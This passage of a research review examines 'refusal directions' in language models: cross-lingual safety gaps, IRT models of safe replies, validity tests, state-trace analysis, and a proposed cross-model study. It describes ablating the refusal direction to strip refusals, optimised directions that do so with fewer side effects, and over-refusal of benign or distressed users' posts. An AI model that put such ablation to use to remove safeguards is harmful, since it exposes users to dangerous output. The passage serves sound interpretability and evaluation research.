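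Wang and colleagues suggest that models with a shared direction still refuse less outside English because their activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages. They measured this separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from prompts of the same kind and b its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a = 2 and b = 4, the score is 0.5, and if the distances are equal, it is 0. The table compares the average scores with how often the unmodified models complied with harmful requests.

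| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, compliance | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, compliance | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, silhouette score | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

In Gemma, compliance rises as the separation between harmful and harmless prompts falls. In Llama, English has the best separation and the lowest compliance, but Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Yoruba's harmful prompts lying close together, which can raise the silhouette score even when those prompts are not far from the harmless ones. The score also uses distances in every direction, so it doesn't necessarily measure how far prompts lie along the refusal direction.

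### Why safety behaviour differs between languages

Zhang and colleagues, whose 61 model configurations nearly fit one dimension on MultiJail, studied the language gap from the outside. They extended the 2PL model to separate several reasons why a reply might be less safe in one language than in another:

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here α_i is the discrimination of prompt i, β_i is its difficulty in English, and θ_j is the general safety of model j. The other terms are adjustments for language L:

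- γ_L is a shift in difficulty for the language as a whole.
- δ_jL is how much safer or less safe model j is in that language than its general level predicts.
- τ_iL is extra difficulty for one prompt in that language. It is a form of differential item functioning (DIF), with languages as the groups.

In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero. For example, if a model has θ = 2 and an English prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, the probability of a safe reply is σ(2), or 0.88. In another language with γ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and δ = −0.5, the probability is σ(1.5 − 1), or 0.62.

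Responses alone can't fully separate these terms, because adding 1 to γ_L and to every model's δ_jL changes no prediction. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to work alike in all languages, held those prompts' τ values close to zero, and assumed that most other τ values were small.

The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least training data. Excluding the 40 chosen prompts, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after the adjustment for the language as a whole, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for prompts about theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, although a few of the largest gaps came from clear translation errors, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car".

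Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English. These included all 16 versions of Grok, which gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers used a language model to check Grok's replies for incomprehension, which could make a model appear safe in Bengali, and found it in only 2.2% of cases.

### A shared direction with weaker activation

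Wang and colleagues found that refusals in different languages depend on a common direction, and Zhang and colleagues found that the rate of safe replies varies by language. These results are compatible because a model can use the same direction in every language and still activate it less in some.

Suppose the log-odds of refusal equal the projection minus 4, and the same harmful request has a projection of 6 in English, 5 in German and 3 in Yoruba. Ablation sets the projection to 0 in every language, and steering adds 3.

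| Language | Projection | Normal refusal rate | After ablation | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 88% | 2% | 99% |
| German | 5 | 73% | 2% | 98% |
| Yoruba | 3 | 27% | 2% | 88% |

Ablation removes nearly all refusals in each language and steering restores most of them, although the unmodified model refuses far less often in Yoruba. In the IRT model, a drop in projection that affected all prompts and models equally would appear in γ, a drop in only one model would appear in δ, and a drop for only one prompt would appear in τ.

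*Minionese* provides some direct evidence that activation along the main refusal direction is weaker in languages other than English. It reports that, in small models, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction averaged 9.7 in English and 5.3 in other languages for Qwen, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama.

Zhang and colleagues' predictions are also consistent with a common process across languages. When they left one language out of the fitting, their statistical model still distinguished safe from unsafe replies in that language with an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe reply receives a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5.) They could not have predicted so well if a language model's safety in one language had little to do with its safety in others. But separate processes that developers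 strengthened together could produce the same result.

No model appears in both studies, so we don't know whether weaker activation explains the language gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured. The languages they found most vulnerable also differ from Yoruba, the one that stood out for Wang and colleagues. Weaker activation also can't explain Grok's results, which would require stronger refusal activation in Bengali than in English, or a lower threshold in Bengali.

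The refusal direction shared across languages gives evaluators a reason to treat translated prompts as tests of the same attribute, at least in the open-weight models where researchers have found it. But translated prompts may still differ in difficulty, and models may rank differently in each language. A model that is stricter than Grok in English could be more lenient than Grok in Bengali, and evaluators would need responses in both languages to find out.

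### Closed models and circular checks

Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models because the developers don't release the weights. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, every configuration was closed except the four DeepSeek ones, and the single-direction experiments they cite to support their result used other models. A developer could test its own models and publish the results, but other researchers couldn't repeat the work without access.

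This leaves a gap at the stricter end of the scale. In the HarmBench data of Stewart and colleagues, closed models had an average score of 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507. Activation evidence from open-weight models therefore mostly concerns the more lenient models, and the process behind refusal might differ in stricter ones. Their DIF analysis is slightly reassuring because it flagged no prompts when comparing closed and open-weight models with the same estimated trait level. But their cutoff for flagging prompts was strict, and two models can respond alike for different internal reasons.

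Activation evidence can also be circular. If researchers compute a refusal direction from a benchmark's own prompts, those prompts will lie far along it whether or not they measure refusal. Suppose activations were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The difference between the average of 128 harmful prompts and the average of 128 harmless ones would still have a length of about √(2 × 4,096/128) = 8 by chance. Along that difference vector, the two averages would be 8 standard deviations apart. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so the effect would be smaller but would not disappear.

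Testing a refusal direction on new prompts from the same benchmark removes the effect of chance differences between prompts, because those differences do not carry over. It doesn't remove the effect of features that the benchmark's prompts share, such as blunt commands or a narrow set of topics. Wang and colleagues computed their directions and tested them using prompts from the same collection, which includes prompts from AdvBench. Their directions can show that refusal transfers between languages, but they would be weak evidence that AdvBench measures refusal.

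Epifantsev and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their direction from a separate dataset, BeaverTails, and comparing prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. This made the check on WMDP independent but possibly less precise, since the two datasets cover different subjects. That mismatch may explain some of the gap between 0.11 for often-refused WMDP questions and 0.34 for the harmful reference prompts.

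## What behavioural evidence can validate in a refusal direction

Steering and ablation show that a vector affects refusal, but not that it represents refusal. A vector that encoded only how dangerous a request is would pass both tests, because removing it would hide the danger from the model and adding it would make harmless requests seem dangerous. Behavioural evidence can help decide whether a vector should be called a "refusal direction".

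In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a measure must agree with other measures of the same attribute (convergent validity) and be distinct from measures of other attributes (discriminant validity). A new anxiety test, for example, should agree with clinicians' ratings of anxiety much more closely than with scores on a vocabulary test.

Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that two measures can agree just because they use the same method. Suppose researchers find a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction in one model and project 500 prompts onto both. If the refusal projection correlates at 0.5 with how often the model refuses but at 0.8 with the harmfulness projection, the label "refusal direction" would not be justified by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because the projection is more closely related to another projection than to refusal.

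### Do projections predict refusal of new prompts?

The basic convergent test is whether projections onto the direction predict refusal of prompts that researchers did not use to find it. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between refused and accepted prompts. On new prompts, the cosine similarity between activations and this direction averaged 0.57 for refused prompts and −0.14 for accepted ones.

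This test is weak if most refused prompts are harmful and most accepted ones are harmless, because a vector that tracked harmfulness would pass too. Harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses are more informative, as these invented average projections illustrate.

| What the vector tracks | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Benign, refused | Benign, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
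| Danger | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Published results for wrongly refused benign prompts conflict. Those of Zhao and colleagues fit a vector that tracks refusal, while those in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* fit one that tracks danger. The second study's choice of layer may have contributed to the conflict. It used the layer where the average projections of refused harmful prompts and answered benign prompts differed most, but these could also differ greatly at a layer that encoded only danger.

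A harder test uses a category of prompt that was absent when researchers computed the direction. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how models reply to social-media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These posts mostly express distress rather than ask for anything harmful, so refusing to engage can be a safety failure. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm.

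Projections onto this direction predicted which posts a model would refuse. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the AUC for telling refused posts from answered ones was between 0.73 and 0.90 across three datasets, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was between 0.88 and 0.93. This is good convergent evidence, because the direction predicted refusals in a category that wasn't used to define it. But the direction could still be a danger vector, since the models may refuse the posts that look most like dangerous requests.

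Ablation also worked on the new category. In Llama, it reduced refusals of every kind from between 30% and 39% of posts to at most 0.7%. In Phi-4-mini, it almost eliminated outright refusals, but many softer ones remained, such as replies that only refer the person elsewhere. On posts from Reddit, Phi-4-mini's overall refusal rate fell only from 35.3% to 18.6%. (These rates come from sets of posts that the researchers had enriched with refusals.)

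Researchers can also start from a change in behaviour and look for its internal counterpart. Goel and colleagues gave the models a response protocol developed with clinicians. It lowered the refusal rate and reduced the projection by roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama. To test whether the lower projection caused the lower refusal rate, they subtracted the average decrease from activations without the protocol and added it back to activations with it.

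The projection fell along with refusal in both Phi-4-mini and Llama. On the Reddit posts, subtracting this decrease lowered Phi-4-mini's refusal rate from 35.3% to 15.2%, and adding it back raised the rate from 1.7% to 10.5%. Random shifts of the same size did not produce this pattern. In Llama, subtracting the decrease also lowered refusal, but random shifts had comparable effects, and adding it back had no effect. There is therefore good evidence that the decrease explains part of the change in refusal in Phi-4-mini, but not in Llama.

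### TruthfulQA as a discriminant test

If a vector carries only refusal, removing it should leave unrelated abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues tested this by editing each model's weights so that no layer could write to the refusal direction, which is equivalent to ablating it everywhere. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic barely changed on average. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

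Wollschläger and colleagues made the same comparison with their optimised directions, which they had trained to remove refusal with few side effects. The table gives TruthfulQA scores for four of their seven models.

| Model | Unmodified | Difference-in-means direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
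| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of the two directions removed refusal about equally well, with attack success rates of 78.6% and 79.9%. But ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, while ablating the optimised one lowered it by 4.4. At least 3.6 points of the larger loss were therefore unnecessary for removing refusal. Across the seven models, the optimised direction reduced the loss by 40% on average, although it made almost no difference in Qwen 2.5 3B.

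In the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01 across models. One might expect stricter models to be more truthful if one vector supports both refusal and truthful answers.

One explanation is that the difference-in-means vector captures more than refusal. The optimised direction is good evidence for this, because it removes about as much refusal with smaller side effects. A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and some of that may matter for truthfulness.

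The remaining loss is harder to explain. Arditi and colleagues note that some TruthfulQA categories, such as conspiracies, misinformation and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. A truthful answer often has to reject the premise of the question, and a model may do this partly through the same features it uses to decline a request. In that case, no vector could remove refusal without also making the model somewhat less truthful.

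Wollschläger and colleagues examined this trade-off in Qwen 2.5 3B by varying how heavily the training penalised changes on harmless prompts. Increasing the penalty at first reduced side effects with little loss of attack success, but beyond a certain point attack success dropped sharply. They measured side effects as an average over four benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the TruthfulQA loss is unavoidable.

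The other explanation is that relations within a model differ from relations between models. Ablation could lower truthfulness in every model even if strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated across models. The TruthfulQA scores of the seven unmodified models have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Suppose removing the refusal component costs a typical model 5 points, but the strength of that component varies little between models, so that it adds a standard deviation of only 1 point to their scores. If everything else that affects truthfulness has a standard deviation of 8 and is unrelated to strictness, the correlation between strictness and truthfulness is

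1/√(1² + 8²) ≈ 0.12

With the 134 models in the factor analysis, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 0.09, so an observed value of 0.01 would not be surprising.

Both explanations could be right. The two results also come from different measures. The ablation studies used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored written answers. Their truthfulness factor also includes a refusal benchmark, Do-Not-Answer. The ablation result matters more for naming the vector, because the name is a claim about what the vector does inside a model. The near-zero correlation is a reason to score refusal and truthfulness separately when comparing models, but it can't show that the vector carries only refusal.

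The posts about suicidal thoughts provide another discriminant test, because ablating a vector that carried only refusal should not affect whether a model recognises risk. When Goel and colleagues ablated the direction on these Reddit posts, the share of replies that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 49.8% to 38.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 73.7% to 52.6% for Llama. Ablating a random direction did not lower the share. The vector may therefore carry some recognition of risk, or the refusals themselves may often have named the risk, so that removing them also removed those mentions. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking only at posts that a model answered both before and after ablation.

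### Using behavioural factors to choose prompts

Behavioural studies can also help researchers compute a better direction. If a share p of the harmful prompts belongs to one kind and the rest to another, the difference-in-means vector is

r = p u + (1 − p) v

where u and v are the vectors that each kind would give on its own, using the same harmless prompts. Suppose ordinary harmful requests give u = (4, 0) and copyright requests give v = (0, 4). If a quarter of the prompts concern copyright, as in HarmBench, then r = (3, 1). This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with u but only 0.32 with v. Researchers might call it the refusal direction even though it hardly represents copyright refusals.

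Models' copyright and standard traits on HarmBench correlate weakly, which is a reason to compute a separate refusal direction for each and test both directions by ablation. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that these two benchmarks loaded on different factors, although the scoring method may explain the split.

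Factors can also help researchers decide what ablation should leave unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method can penalise changes on any chosen set of prompts. Researchers could include some TruthfulQA questions in that set and use the rest to check whether ablating the new direction still harms truthfulness.

IRT estimates could help separate refusal from danger. For each model, researchers could select harmful prompts whose difficulty is close to the model's trait, so that it refuses about half of them. A direction computed from these refused and answered prompts would depend less on how dangerous the prompts are, since prompts of similar difficulty tend to be similarly dangerous.

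However, factors describe how models differ, so grouping prompts by factor gives only a hypothesis about how any one model processes them. Prompts in the same group can also differ in important ways that the factors don't capture. Joad and colleagues found that two selections of prompts from the same dataset produced directions whose ablation had very different effects.

### Testing for one variable with state-trace analysis

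A vector could have convergent and discriminant validity and still be only one of several influences on refusal. State-trace analysis tests whether one variable can account for two measures, without assuming a particular curve such as the logistic. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) attributes the method's foundations to Bamber's work in 1979 and its best-known result to Dunn and Kirsner in 1988.

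Suppose a variable θ determines two refusal rates, x = g₁(θ) and y = g₂(θ), and both rise with θ. Knowing x is then enough to find θ, and θ determines y:

y = g₂(g₁⁻¹(x))

Since both functions rise, y must rise with x. If researchers measure both rates under several conditions and plot one against the other, all the points should lie on a single rising curve. Ignoring sampling error, two points rule out such a curve if one has a higher x and the other a higher y.

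The conditions need to differ in more than one way. If researchers change only the steering strength along one vector, the points will lie on a single curve no matter how many internal variables respond.

Goel and colleagues did not use state-trace analysis, but their results for Phi-4-mini include one example that passes and one that fails. In the table, x is the percentage of posts that the model refused in any way, and y is the percentage it refused outright. SH-Detection is a dataset of social-media posts annotated for self-harm.

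| Condition | SH-Detection: x | SH-Detection: y | Reddit: x | Reddit: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction ablated | 14.1 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 0.5 |
| No protocol, decrease subtracted | 16.3 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| No protocol | 37.4 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 19.7 |
| Protocol, decrease added back | 47.0 | 43.8 | 10.5 | 7.3 |

On SH-Detection, outright refusals rise along with overall refusals, so the four points could lie on one rising curve. The points for the Reddit posts can't, because the rate of outright refusal falls from 7.3% to 3.7% and 0.5% as the overall rate rises from 10.5% to 15.2% and 18.6%. Each rate is based on 646 posts, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the first and last of these three points.

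A single overall level therefore can't explain the Reddit results, but a single variable whose value varies by post still could, because the rates are averages over many posts. Suppose this variable is θ, and the model refuses softly when θ is between 1 and 3 and outright when it is above 3. In one condition, θ is 4 for 10% of posts and 0 for the rest, so the model refuses 10%, all outright. In another, θ is 2 for 20% of posts and 0 for the rest, so it refuses 20%, none outright. The outright rate falls as the total rate rises, so the two points don't fit a rising curve, even though θ determines every reply. To rule out such a variable, researchers would need many replies to each post under each condition and a separate plot for each post.

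The steering results from Joad and colleagues are also inconclusive. Steering Gemma at strength 10 along the direction for help with crimes made it refuse 95% of harmful prompts and 22% of benign ones. At strength 30 along the direction for unsupported requests, it refused 91% and 38%. The second setting produced more refusals of benign prompts but fewer of harmful ones, which goes against a single rising curve. But with only 100 harmful prompts, the difference of 4 percentage points could easily be chance.

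The test also depends on the choice of measures. Ashby and Bamber point out that a single variable produces a curve that rises and then falls if one of the measures does so as the variable increases. The share of prompts handled correctly did this in the earlier example of lenient and strict models, so a plot of that share against the refusal rate could fail to rise even if one variable determined both.

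### Why one behavioural factor would not confirm one direction

A single rising curve shows how many variables changed between conditions, but not how many systems produce the behaviour. Ashby and Bamber prove that changing one variable leads to the same prediction whether the theory has one system or 27. In their example from research on how people categorise objects, one system handles one task and a different system handles another. This two-system theory still produced a single rising curve when only one parameter varied.

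The same limit applies to a one-factor result across many models, because several mechanisms whose strengths rise and fall together can also produce it. Even if researchers knew that each model had only one refusal variable, they could not tell from responses alone which vector carried it. In a model with a cone of refusal directions, many vectors pass the steering and ablation tests.

Evidence of several variables within one model would be more informative. If refusals of dangerous requests and of copyright requests failed the state-trace test prompt by prompt, no single variable that raises both kinds of refusal could mediate them. Finding several factors across models would be weaker evidence, because models can differ in their patterns of projections even if each has only one mediator.

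### A study that would test the missing premise

Arguing from a single direction to a single scale requires evidence that a given prompt affects the projection similarly in different models. No published study appears to have tested this across a large pool of models. Goel and colleagues recorded projections for the same posts in six open-weight models, but used them to study refusal within each model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have responses from 192 models but did not examine their activations. The earlier comparison of 24 fine-tuned models measured both activations and behaviour, but used neutral prompts and a single base model.

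A joint study could use 100 open-weight models from as many developers as possible. It would need a large set of prompts covering several kinds of harm, copyright, and harmless requests that resemble the ones models refuse. The researchers would split this set into halves with the same mix of topics. They would compute each model's refusal direction from a separate dataset and check it by steering and ablation, then record each prompt's projection onto that direction in every model.

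Raw projections have different units in different models, so the researchers would standardise them within each model by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four prompts have projections of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one model and 10, 20, 30 and 40 in another. After standardising, both sets become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the models have the same pattern. A third model with projections of 2, 8, 4 and 6 has a different pattern, and its correlation with theirs is only 0.4.

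The main test would be how well these patterns agree across models, both among harmful prompts and within each topic. High agreement over the whole set would not be enough, because almost any two models will place bomb instructions above a cake recipe. Researchers would also need to allow for error in the directions, which they could estimate by computing each direction twice from different prompts. If patterns from two versions of the same model's direction correlated at 0.8, and patterns from different models correlated at 0.6, the corrected agreement between models would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

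To connect the projections with behaviour, the researchers would collect several replies to every prompt. They would use the first half of the prompts to estimate the slope and threshold that link each model's refusal rate to its projections. They would then use these two numbers and the projections for the second half to predict how strict the model is on those prompts. They could compare this prediction with IRT estimates fitted only to the replies to the second half.

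A good match would not prove much, because a model's plain refusal rate on the first half would probably predict its strictness on the second half as well. The projections would be more useful if they explained responses that the IRT model mispredicted. For instance, if a model refused more copyright requests than its trait predicted, its projections for those requests should be unusually high compared with other models'. The table shows what the main combinations of results would suggest.

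| Do projections have similar patterns across models? | Does one trait fit the responses? | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The premise holds for these models, and the direction may help explain the scale. |
| Yes | No | Models differ in how steeply refusal rises with the projection, or something else also affects refusal. |
| No | Yes | The scale works, but the measured directions don't explain it. |
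| No | No | Differences between the patterns may explain why one trait fails. |

An intervention could then test whether the differences in pattern cause the differences in behaviour. If two models differed mainly in how often they refused copyright requests, researchers could steer one of them on those requests alone until its standardised projections matched the other's. If the patterns explain the difference in refusals, the steered model should refuse copyright requests about as often as the other model, and its replies to all other requests should stay the same.
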